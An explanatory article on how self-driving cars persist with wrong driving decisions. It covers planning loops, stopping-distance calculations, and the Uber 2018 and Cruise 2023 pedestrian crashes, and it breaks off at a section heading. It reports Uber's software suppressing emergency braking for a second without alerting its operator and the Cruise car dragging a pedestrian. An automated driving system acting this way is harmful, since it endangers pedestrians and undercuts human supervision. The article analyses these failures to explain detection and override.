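# Self-driving cars that persist with a wrong decision: how this causes crashes, and how to detect and override it

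## How a self-driving car decides, and what it means to persist with a wrong decision

In a self-driving car, software perceives the road, predicts what other road users will do, plans a path and operates the steering, accelerator and brakes. It repeats these steps many times a second, so most of its mistakes are brief. For example, the software might mistake a plastic bag for an animal and brake lightly, then identify the bag from new measurements a tenth of a second later and drive on.

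A self-driving car persists with a wrong decision when it keeps acting on that decision after the available evidence should have led it to change it. Persistence is hard to identify because good driving also involves sticking to decisions. To someone watching from the pavement, a car persisting with a bad lane change looks much like a car sensibly completing a good one.

### The decision loop

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, uses a fairly typical loop, as Wessling described in *How Zoox robotaxis make predictions while on the road* (2022). Cameras, radar, infrared sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) cover more than 100 metres around the car. The software combines their data with a stored map of speed limits, intersection layouts and traffic lights. It detects and classifies cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and tracks each one by linking its position in one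 set of measurements to its position in the next. Many of the speeds the software uses come from this tracking, because cameras and most lidars, unlike radar, can't measure speed directly.

A neural network, a program that learns its task from examples, then predicts a range of possible paths for every moving road user over about the next eight seconds, with a probability for each path. The planner uses these predictions to choose a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, usually covering the next few seconds. Finally, in the classical design described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a control layer converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

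Zoox's software recalculates its predictions every tenth of a second. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar figure for a full-sized car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car took an average of 122 milliseconds to go from perception to decision, before the brakes or steering began to move. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.7 metres in that time, so even a perfect decision is based on slightly old information about the road.

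The parts of the loop need not all run at the same rate. The Zoox patent *Trajectory generation and execution architecture* (Linscott, Somers and colleagues, 2019) describes a route planner that might run 10 times a second and a trajectory module that might run 100 times a second. A decision module between them issues instructions such as "change lanes" or "turn left", and a separate computer carries out the finished trajectory at an even higher rate. A car can therefore persist with a bad instruction while computing a hundred new trajectories a second, because every one of them can be a new way of carrying out that instruction.

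### Separate modules or one trained network

The loop described so far is modular. Engineers build perception, prediction, planning and control as separate programs, each of which passes its results to the next, so they can test, repair or replace one without touching the others. The weakness is in the interfaces between these programs. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call them brittle because a planner may have to work from delayed or simplified summaries that leave out information in the original sensor data. For example, if the perception module passes on only "truck, moving at 15 metres per second", the planner has no way to tell whether the measurements behind that summary were poor.

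The alternative is to train the whole system together on the final task, so that each driving error is used to correct every part that contributed to it. Tesla goes furthest with this approach. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, its head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), described one large network that takes in camera video, maps, navigation, audio and the car's own motion and produces the next steering and acceleration. Elluswamy roughly estimates that 30 seconds of input from seven cameras comes to about two billion units of data, which the network must reduce to two. Elluswamy concedes that modules are easier for developers to debug, but argues that they put a low ceiling on performance because they restrict the information passed between them, and because nobody can write down in advance every small judgement a driver makes, such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane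 to avoid a giant puddle.

In practice the two designs overlap a good deal. Guan and colleagues say the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded, since many systems with that label still build maps, lists of objects and other intermediate results. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the phrase describes a way of training, which can also be used for a system with modules. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the company trains its model end to end but keeps explicit objects and road features inside it, and a separate layer on board checks each trajectory the model generates. Tesla's network can also output detected vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, which engineers use to trace a bad action to its cause.

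A car of either design can persist with a wrong decision. Programmers wrote this behavior into the software behind two well-known crashes, and trained models can learn it from their data. The design does affect how easily an engineer can find the error. A modular system stores its conclusions explicitly, for example as "truck, moving", so a person or another program can compare them with the measurements. In a single network, the same mistake may exist only as a pattern across millions of numbers, unless the network also produces outputs that expose it.

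### Three conditions

A car persists with a wrong decision when all of the following hold:

1. The decision is wrong. Carrying on with it leads to a collision or another serious danger that some available action would avoid.
2. Evidence against the decision has reached the car.
3. The car goes on acting on the decision anyway.

"Wrong" describes continuing with the decision now, not the original choice. A decision can be right when the software makes it and become wrong two seconds later because a child has stepped off the kerb. "Reached the car" means the data are in the car's computers, whether or not the software uses them properly. Otherwise, the definition would excuse a car that records an obstacle and then discards the recording.

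The last condition is somewhat vague. A car that needs an eighth of a second to turn measurements into a decision cannot drop a decision faster than that, and how much extra delay counts as persistence depends on how much time the situation leaves. Warning signs also always look clear after a crash, so a fair test is whether competent processing of the same data, at the time, would have changed the decision.

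The plastic bag example does not meet this test for persistence because the car abandoned its wrong decision at once. Such mistakes may be common, and they can be uncomfortable or even cause a rear-end collision. Later cycles of the loop correct them, but each cycle reproduces a persistent error.

A hardware fault is a different kind of failure, and the car industry has a separate standard, ISO 26262, for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, excludes those faults and covers hazards that arise when the equipment works as built but its specification or performance is inadequate. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places crashed firmware and a light detector that has lost sensitivity under ISO 26262, dirt on a radar cover under ISO 21448, and a cracked lens that lets in moisture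 partly under each. Persistence with a wrong decision falls mostly under ISO 21448, although a programming error can bring it under ISO 26262. A simple check can detect a dead camera because its signal stops, but that check would not detect a wrong plan in a car whose equipment is all working.

That leaves wavering between plans, which is close to the opposite of persistence, and justified commitment, where the car keeps its plan because the evidence against it is weak or every alternative is worse. Both relate to why anyone would build a car that sticks to its plans.

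### Why designers want some commitment

Planning from scratch in every cycle is a poor remedy for persistence because the car can keep switching between plans. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) examines planners that generate several candidate trajectories from the current camera images and choose the one with the highest score. For example, a car may be able to pass a parked van now or wait behind it. If the two options score almost the same, a little noise in the images can reverse their ranking, so the car starts to pull out, brakes, and pulls out again. Passengers feel jerking, and nearby drivers, who predict the car's next move from its current motion, get contradictory signals. A planner that uses only the current images also loses track of anything briefly out of sight, such as a cyclist behind a bus.

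*From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (2023) measures this wavering as the distance between where two successive plans would put the car at the same future moment. At intersections, a simple planner using hand-written rules for following cars and changing lanes shifted that position by 0.58 metres from one plan to the next. A learned model designed to produce diverse predictions shifted it by 3.65 metres because it kept switching between options. Improving individual plans does not necessarily make successive plans more consistent. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), expanded training raised a planner's overall score on a difficult benchmark from 50.8 to 56.1, but its score for agreement between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3 on the benchmark's simulated continuations.

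Lane changes show most clearly why repeatedly switching plans is dangerous. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) assumes that a lane change takes three seconds. A car that replans ten times a second has thirty chances to switch plans in that time, and if it switched several times, it could end up stopped across the line between two lanes.

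Song and colleagues' remedy, MomAD, uses earlier plans to guide each new one. In each cycle it generates 18 candidate trajectories and picks the one closest to the previous plan. To compare two paths, it measures the distance from each point on either path to the nearest point on the other, and uses the largest of these distances. It then blends information from the earlier plans into the chosen candidate, generates a new set of trajectories and selects the best-scoring one. On recorded turns, over a six-second horizon, MomAD cut the rate of predicted collisions by 26 percent compared with an earlier planner and brought successive plans about a metre closer together. That test covered only 17 scenes, but MomAD also successfully completed more routes in a separate driving simulation. Some commitment to earlier plans therefore seems to make driving safer as well as smoother.

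### When to let go

A remembered plan can be out of date. In *Not All History Helps*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), who include one of MomAD's designers, found a recorded scene in which MomAD's trajectory stayed close to the human driver's for three seconds, then drifted away under the influence of an outdated plan. At six seconds, it entered the space that another vehicle would occupy. No real collision occurred, because the test compares planned paths with recordings. The error arose because MomAD assigns its remembered plans weights that always add up to one. It can shift weight from one old plan to another, but it has no explicit way to ignore them all.

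Liu and colleagues built a replacement, StableDrive, that learns how much influence the last plan should have on the current one. It cut predicted collisions at six seconds by 13 percent compared with their own reproduction of MomAD, and using one previous cycle worked better than using two or four. They also report that old plans tend to go bad when the car brakes, stops, sets off again or settles in behind a different vehicle. The shape of the planned path can then still look right while the speeds along it are wrong. Smoothness is therefore not a reliable sign of safety, since a car that drives steadily into the back of a truck would score very well on a measure of agreement between successive plans.

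Another approach is to plan the exit along with the manoeuvre. The forced-merge planner, which uses three-second lane changes, can abandon a lane change at any time step, and its options include paths back to the original lane. *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that being able to abort lets a car overtake safely in more situations.

Philosophers have studied the general problem of when an agent should reconsider its plan. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* builds on Michael Bratman's theory that intentions let an agent with limited resources balance stability and flexibility. By default, such an agent ignores options that conflict with its plan, so it needs a quick check to decide when to consider them. The check must take less computation than deliberating again, or the agent might as well always deliberate from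 scratch, and a check that simple will sometimes be wrong. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option looks good enough on some dimension that takes almost no effort to assess. For a car, a natural choice would be the distance to the nearest object in its path.

The argument needs some adjusting for driving. Driving software already replans several times a second, so computing is only part of the drawback of reconsidering. Changing plans can also jerk the car, confuse the driver behind, or leave the car halfway between lanes. These problems are small next to a collision, which suggests that a car should need less evidence to abandon a plan as the danger of keeping it grows.

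### The definition on three imagined cases

Suppose a car is one second into a three-second lane change when a vehicle 30 metres behind it in the new lane speeds up. If the gap is closing at 5 metres per second, 20 metres will remain when the car finishes, and continuing is justified commitment. If the gap is closing at 15 metres per second, it will be gone just as the lane change ends. Continuing is then persistence if the car's sensors have measured that speed and its old lane is still free. But if a third vehicle has filled the old lane, continuing, perhaps while accelerating, may be the least bad option. In that case the car is not persisting with a wrong decision, even though its decision to change lanes has turned out badly.

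Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second comes up behind a stopped truck that its software has classified as moving at 15. With ten scans a second, the car should get half a metre closer to the truck with each scan, but it gets two metres closer. The difference could be noise after one scan, but after five the truck is seven and a half metres nearer than it should be. If the car still holds its speed, all three conditions are met. Something similar can happen with real vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes Waymo software that could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that sat at a persistent angle instead of following directly behind the vehicle towing it. Because the angle persisted, so did the evidence against the prediction. Whether such an error counts as persistence depends on how long the software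 keeps its prediction despite that evidence.

In the last case, a dark piece of debris lies on an unlit road, and no sensor detects it before the car hits it. The decision to keep going was wrong and the result may be just as bad, but this is not persistence, because the car had no evidence of the debris. Better sensors or a lower speed might have helped, but a second program checking the same data would not have. If the lidar had recorded the debris and a filter had discarded the points as noise in scan after scan, the case would count as persistence. A second program could then have helped, but only if it received the data before it was filtered.

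### Detecting and overriding

Cariani distinguishes reconsidering a plan, which means reopening the question, from revising it, which means changing the rest of the plan to fit a new answer. Detecting a self-driving car's persistent error and overriding it are separate tasks in a similar way. To detect the error, a person or a monitor (a system that watches the driving software or its planned trajectory) must establish from data the car already has that the current decision is wrong, even though the software still ranks it above the alternatives. An override replaces the software's command with another, which requires a better action and the authority to impose it.

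Detection and override can fail separately. A monitor may raise a correct alarm but have no connection to the brakes. A safety driver with a foot over the brake pedal may be looking elsewhere, or may see the truck and assume that the car has detected it too. An override after the last moment to brake, the latest time at which full braking still avoids the collision, can at best reduce the force of the impact.

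## How long a wrong decision can stand before a collision is unavoidable

A car heading for an obstacle can follow a wrong plan and still avoid a collision if it brakes while it has room to stop. At 45 mph, a car that detects an obstacle 40 metres ahead must start braking within about half a second to stop in time.

### Stopping distance and time to collision

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts:

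stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

A car's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before it brakes, and *a* is its deceleration, the rate at which it loses speed. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to slow. The second is the braking distance, which quadruples when the speed doubles. Formal safe-distance rules for self-driving cars build on the same formula.

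A car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) that slows by 7 metres per second every second (7 m/s²) stops in 29 metres if it brakes without delay. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Uber's test cars had a top speed of 45 mph in the 2018 Tempe tests, and their software limited braking to 7 m/s².

Engineers often express the danger as a time to collision instead of a distance. This is the time left before impact if everyone carries on as they are. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the measure to Hayward in 1972. Euro NCAP, the European car safety testing programme, calculates it by assuming that the car and its target both hold their current speed. For a stationary obstacle, it is the distance divided by the car's speed.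 Without braking, the example car would cover its 29-metre braking distance in 1.4 seconds, so it must start braking before the time to collision falls below 1.4 seconds. In general, the last moment to brake is when the time to collision equals *v* / (2*a*), which is 0.8 seconds at 25 mph and 2.1 seconds at 65 mph.

A calculated time to collision is only as accurate as the prediction it is based on. Suppose again that a car travelling at 20 metres per second approaches a stopped truck that its software has classified as moving away at 15. From 40 metres away, the software calculates that the gap is closing at 5 metres per second, so the collision is eight seconds off and braking can wait for more than seven. The collision is actually two seconds off, and the car must brake within 0.6 seconds to avoid it. Five scans are enough to show that the truck is much closer than predicted, but they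 take half a second. If the software then needs another eighth of a second to reach a new decision, as the full-sized car running Autoware did, the car brakes slightly too late and hits the truck at about 9 mph.

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) points out that time to collision is often infinite at intersections, because a simple prediction rarely puts two road users in exactly the same place at the same moment. A car can therefore have an infinite time to collision with a cyclist who is about to turn across its path.

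### What a delay does to the impact

If a stationary obstacle is 40 metres ahead of the car travelling at 45 mph, the car has 11 metres more than it needs to stop, which it covers in 0.55 seconds. If it brakes after half a second, it stops a metre short of the obstacle. If it brakes after one second, it hits the obstacle at about 25 mph, and if it brakes after one and a half seconds, at about 37 mph.

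The car could make up for a delay by braking harder, but not for long. With 40 metres left, it must brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time. A second later, with 20 metres left, it would have to brake at just over 10 m/s². In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, a conference paper on emergency steering, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues take 10 m/s² as the hardest a compact car can brake.

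Impact speed rises fastest with delay just after the last moment when braking could prevent the collision. Braking a tenth of a second too late already means an impact at 12 mph. This is because a car braking at a steady rate loses half of its speed in the last quarter of its braking distance, and braking late cuts off the end of that distance, where the car would have lost the most speed per metre.

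*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) estimates a pedestrian's risk of death at different impact speeds, using 202 US crashes that involved people aged 16 or over. The estimated risk is roughly 3 percent at 25 mph and 25 percent at 37 mph, so braking half a second later, which raises the impact speed from 25 to 37 mph, makes death about eight times as likely. With no braking, the car would hit the pedestrian at 45 mph, which is between the speeds for a 50 percent risk (42 mph) and a 75 percent risk (48 mph).

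Pedestrians who survive a collision may still be seriously injured. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2024) puts the risk of serious injury at 32 percent at 25 mph and 67 percent at 35 mph. The risk also depends on the vehicle's height. At 35 mph, it is 52 percent for a car of median height and 91 percent for a pickup of median height. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample is small and investigators had to reconstruct many of the impact speeds, but the risk clearly rises steeply over this range of speeds.

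### The cost of braking gently

The calculations so far assume that the car reaches full braking instantly. Real cars take time to reach it, and engineers call the rate at which deceleration changes "jerk". Limiting jerk makes a ride more comfortable, because passengers notice a sudden change in braking more than steady braking, but in an emergency it increases the stopping distance.

If deceleration can increase by at most 5 m/s² each second (a limit of 5 m/s³), the example car takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking at 7 m/s². It travels 26 metres in that time and is still going at 34 mph. It needs about 42 metres to stop, so its last moment to brake moves from 1.4 to 2.1 seconds before impact. With a limit of 20 m/s³, the car reaches full braking in 0.35 seconds and stops in about 32 metres, so its last moment to brake is 1.6 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, Uber's software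 used the lower limit until its fatal crash in 2018 and the higher one afterwards.

The table gives the speed at which the car hits the obstacle 40 metres ahead.

| Delay before braking | Full braking at once | Jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | Jerk limit of 5 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | stops in time | stops in time | 13 mph |
| 0.5 s | stops in time | 13 mph | 30 mph |
| 1 s | 25 mph | 30 mph | 39 mph |
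| 1.5 s | 37 mph | 40 mph | 44 mph |

With the gentle limit, the car hits the obstacle even if it starts braking immediately. As a rule of thumb, a gradual build-up has about the same effect as a delay half as long, so the 1.4-second build-up is equivalent to a delay of roughly 0.7 seconds. One cautious setting in the brake controller could therefore add more delay than the tenth of a second a developer might spend months cutting from the perception software.

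The brakes don't need to be applied so gently. Esquer and colleagues model emergency braking with a delay of 0.065 seconds, followed by a jerk of 25 m/s³. At those values, and with a maximum deceleration of 10 m/s², a car at 45 mph stops in about 26 metres, which is less than the example car needs even with instant braking at 7 m/s².

### Wet roads

Tyre grip limits how quickly a car can slow down. The maximum deceleration is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road multiplied by the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) lists coefficients of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt or concrete and 0.4 to 0.5 for the same surfaces when wet. At 0.4, the example car can brake at only 3.9 m/s². It then needs 52 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at least 2.6 seconds before it would reach the obstacle.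 In the example, it hits the obstacle at 21 mph even if it brakes without delay.

That is close to the advice in The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, which tells British drivers to expect at least double the dry stopping distance in the wet and up to ten times as much on ice or snow. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) assumes better grip, with a friction coefficient of 0.65 for a wet road, which would lengthen the example car's stop by only three metres. The simple formula can also underestimate stopping distance. In the driving simulation of *OSC2Runner* (2026), a car at 80 km/h on wet asphalt reached a peak deceleration of 3.5 m/s². It would have stopped in 70.5 metres if it had held that peak throughout, but it took 125.4 metres.

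A car that doesn't know how slippery the road is doesn't know the last moment it can brake and still avoid a collision. One solution is to calculate a range of possible stopping distances instead of a single number. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (Karjol and Alawneh, 2026) did this by simulating many stops from about 67 mph with random variations in speed, grip, slope, weight and air resistance. The average stopping distance was 79.2 metres, but a car that began braking at that distance had a 47 percent chance of a collision. To cut the chance to 1 percent, it had to begin braking at 111.1 metres, 40 percent farther away. A self-driving car would probably need less extra room, because much of the spread comes from uncertainty about the car's own speed, which it can measure well. Still, a monitor that waits until the calculated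 last moment to brake will be too late in many cases.

### Steering instead of braking

At higher speeds a car can often swerve around an obstacle after it has become too late to stop. Moving sideways by a distance *y* at a steady sideways acceleration *a* takes √(2*y*/*a*) seconds, however fast the car is travelling forwards. The last moment to steer therefore stays at roughly the same number of seconds before impact as speed rises, while the last moment to brake gets earlier.

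For a shift of 2 metres at 7 m/s², the formula gives about 0.8 seconds. A real car needs longer because it has to turn before it can move sideways. In *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023), the car could steer as late as 23 metres from the vehicle ahead in a model that ignores this turning and treats the car as a single point, but it had to steer by 26 and 27 metres in two models that include the turning.

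Esquer and colleagues simulated emergency lane changes by a compact car and compared them with full braking. At 60 km/h (37 mph), the car could avoid a stationary car ahead by steering as late as 1.01 seconds before impact or braking as late as 1.09 seconds before. The advantage of steering grew at higher speeds, while braking was better below 30 km/h. Between 30 and 60 km/h, the better choice depended on how far the car had to move sideways. Their curves suggest that the last moment to steer stays near one second before impact at 45 mph. If so, the example car could just about swerve around its obstacle after the one-second delay that would otherwise end in a 25 mph impact.

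Arab and colleagues found a larger benefit in simulations of a truck blocking a T-junction, where steering manoeuvres avoided 81 percent of the collisions, against 45 percent for braking alone. Those percentages depend on the mix of speeds and distances in the test, and the simulated grip was better than most dry roads offer. When the time to collision was 0.7 seconds or less, no strategy succeeded in more than 27 percent of cases.

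A swerve also needs an empty space to go into, and a car that has just misjudged the road ahead may misjudge the next lane too. When Esquer and colleagues simulated a pedestrian running across the road, steering failed at every speed, while full braking prevented the collision at up to 40 km/h. Braking too late to stop still reduces the speed of impact, whereas a car that swerves unsuccessfully may hit the obstacle, or something else, at nearly full speed.

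### Inevitable collision states

A car that can no longer brake in time may still avoid a collision by steering or even accelerating. A collision is unavoidable once the car is in what Fraichard and Asama call an inevitable collision state. In *Inevitable collision states*, they define this as a state in which a robot will eventually collide with something whatever trajectory it follows. The state includes speed and direction as well as position, and the definition accounts for how the obstacles move.

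*The region of inevitable collision*, in LaValle's textbook, gives the example of a vehicle 2 metres from a large wall at 100 km/h, which can no longer avoid hitting it. The region where a crash is unavoidable is hardly larger than the obstacle at very low speeds, but it grows dramatically as speed increases. Slowing down while uncertain therefore gives the software, or anyone supervising it, more time to find the error.

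Engineers approximate the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable by testing a short list of manoeuvres. Westhofen and colleagues describe a measure called time to react, which is based on the last moment at which at least one of braking, steering or accelerating would still work. An exact answer also requires knowing how everyone nearby will move. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) avoids this problem by working backwards from recorded crashes, using the other vehicles' actual movements to search for an escape at each moment. A car on the road has to rely on predictions, so if it wrongly predicts that a van will stay in its lane, it may also overestimate how long it has left to avoid the van.

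### Errors without a countdown

Some wrong decisions don't put the car on course for an obstacle. A car that drives past a barrier into a closed road may have a hundred metres of empty asphalt ahead, and its time to collision is infinite. It could stop safely at any moment, but it may carry on for minutes. At 25 mph, it would travel 2 kilometres in three minutes.

The evidence against the decision is different here, such as cones, a sign or a police officer's gesture. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* notes that time to collision and similar measures treat only road users on a collision course as critical, so a monitor that only checks for collisions will not raise an alarm. But a remote operator may have time to look through the cameras and tell the car to stop, whereas a margin of half a second would be too short.

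The car can still run out of time without warning if a trench or an oncoming fire engine appears round a bend. Its options then depend on its speed when the obstacle comes into view. On a dry road, it needs less than 2 metres to stop at 10 mph and 29 metres at 45 mph.

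## Persistence written into the program: the Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Investigators found no broken equipment in either car. Each car had detected the woman several seconds before hitting her, and kept going largely because of rules its programmers had written.

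### The Uber crash: changing labels, steady speed

Uber's software labeled each object and used the label to predict the object's path. A label such as "vehicle" or "bicycle" came with an assumed goal, usually to follow the lane the object was in. The software then refined the prediction with the object's tracking history, the record of its earlier positions. Objects labeled "other", meaning unknown, had no goal. The software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

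According to the NTSB, whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as a new one and stopped using its tracking history. It then couldn't calculate how the object was moving until it had measured further positions under the same label. This design is partly reasonable, because a new label can mean that the tracker has jumped from one object to another. But if the label keeps changing, the software never builds up a useful history.

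That is what happened in Tempe. The car was traveling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing its side of the road from left to right, where there was no crosswalk. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
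|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's path | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | standing still or along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer round her |
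| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alert and plan for gradual slowing |

The software kept switching between three labels for the woman, none of them "pedestrian". Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it predicted either that she would stay still in another lane or that she would travel up the left lane alongside the car. Either prediction implied that the car could safely continue, so its decision to drive on persisted even as the labels changed. The car slowed from 45 to 43 mph, but only for a right turn it had planned at the next intersection.

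The positions that the software discarded were enough to predict the collision. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the median. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from that kerb, based on the NTSB's lane widths. Extending a straight line through those two positions at the same pace puts her in the car's lane 3.9 seconds later, just as the car gets there, regardless of how the software classified her. When she entered the left through lane, the car was still 74 metres away, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even with Uber's gentle braking.

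The radar had also estimated her speed when it first detected her. But when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object and could not determine her speed.

Uber's software might have failed to predict the pedestrian's path even if it had labelled her correctly, because it assigned no crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB attributes its failure to recognise her to a design that left out jaywalkers. The software could have predicted her path from her measured speed, but only if it had labelled her a pedestrian and kept that label.

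At 1.5 seconds before impact, with the woman partly in the car's lane, the software labelled her "other" again, assumed she was standing still, and planned to steer round her to the right, although she was walking in that direction. The plan still looked workable for the next two sets of measurements. At 1.2 seconds it no longer did, and by then braking within Uber's limits could not prevent the collision either.

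### Action suppression

At that point the software recognised an emergency and withheld its planned braking for one second. Uber called this action suppression. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding the software's limit on deceleration (7 m/s²) or jerk (5 m/s³). During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The pause also gave the operator in the driver's seat time to take over, but the car gave no alert when the pause began.

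If the danger remained after one second, the software worked out whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator, who had been looking down at a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

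Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because it worried about false alarms, in which the software would detect a nonexistent danger and make the car brake or swerve violently. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be reasonable in a system still under development. It was more critical of combining the pause with software that would not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, which left the operator as the only protection.

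The rule also made the car slower to abandon its plan as the danger grew, when it should have been quicker. The car responded immediately to a hazard that called for moderate braking, but delayed when hard braking was needed. If braking could no longer prevent a crash, the car delayed and then braked very little.

The lost second alone, however, made only a modest difference in Tempe. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds suggests that if the car had begun to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, with its usual gentle build-up, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, a speed at which few pedestrians die. So the pause and the gentle braking together did a lot of harm, and removing only one would have helped much less. The earlier failure to predict her path did more harm than either, because it delayed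 braking until it was too late for gentle braking to work.

### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with new software that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The software could also predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it, raised the jerk limit, and allowed the car to brake hard to make a collision less severe when it could not prevent one. Uber also stopped disabling the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving.

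Uber tested a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. In this simulation, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash.

The simulation is good evidence that the car's sensors had recorded enough information to save her. It is much weaker evidence that any one of the fixes works, because Uber had changed many things at once and knew exactly which crash the software had to avoid. The new software recognised her as a pedestrian so early that the simulation may hardly have tested whether keeping an object's history helps when its label keeps changing.

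Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not led to more hard braking for false emergencies. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, having resumed tests on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Cars need much less room to stop at that speed, so fewer hazards require sudden braking. False alarms could be a bigger problem on faster roads.

### The Cruise crash: a correct prediction and a lost pedestrian

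Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine different aspects of the San Francisco crash. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024), a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines into one in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, which makes the details that count against the car more credible.

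At about 9:29 pm, the empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane, next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both vehicles accelerated towards the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A pedestrian then stepped into that crosswalk against her signal, 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

She crossed the Cruise car's lane first. The software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating. During the 2.6 seconds that she was in its lane, its speed rose from 5.5 to 13.5 mph.

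The prediction was correct, and she left the lane in time. But oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. By then, 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the car's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked each path for conflicts with the car's own trajectory, but did not check whether the two paths conflicted with each other. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, in full view of one of the Cruise car's cameras.

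The Cruise car's software dropped its track of her about a second later and recognised her only intermittently after that. With the track gone, the car began to speed up gently again. Meanwhile the Nissan had carried her forward on its hood and roof. She fell into the Cruise car's lane when it was 6.55 metres away and travelling at 18.4 mph, and it hit her 0.78 seconds later.

Exponent calculated that a command to brake at that moment would have been just early enough to avoid hitting her. The software sent the command about half a second later. The brakes had slowed the car by only 0.5 mph when it hit her at 18.6 mph.

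This was technically a missed chance to avoid the collision completely, as Koopman says, but no real system could have taken it, because software needs time to process its measurements. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, acknowledges that readers may think some delay is unavoidable, but argues that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced the pedestrian's injuries. If the car had sent the command an eighth of a second after she landed, it would probably have hit her at less than 10 mph, according to a rough calculation from Exponent's figures.

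Koopman suggests that the car had a better chance earlier and might have avoided her by slowing down while she was in the crosswalk in front of it. Just not speeding up might have been enough. If the car had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 6 metres farther back when she fell. It could then have stopped in time even if it had waited more than a second to brake, and its actual delay was half a second.

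The Cruise car braked only because of one cautious rule. The software no longer had a reliable track of a pedestrian, but it detected that something occupied the road ahead, and Cruise had programmed it to assume that such an object might be a person. Uber's software, by contrast, assumed that an unknown object was standing still.

### The pull-over

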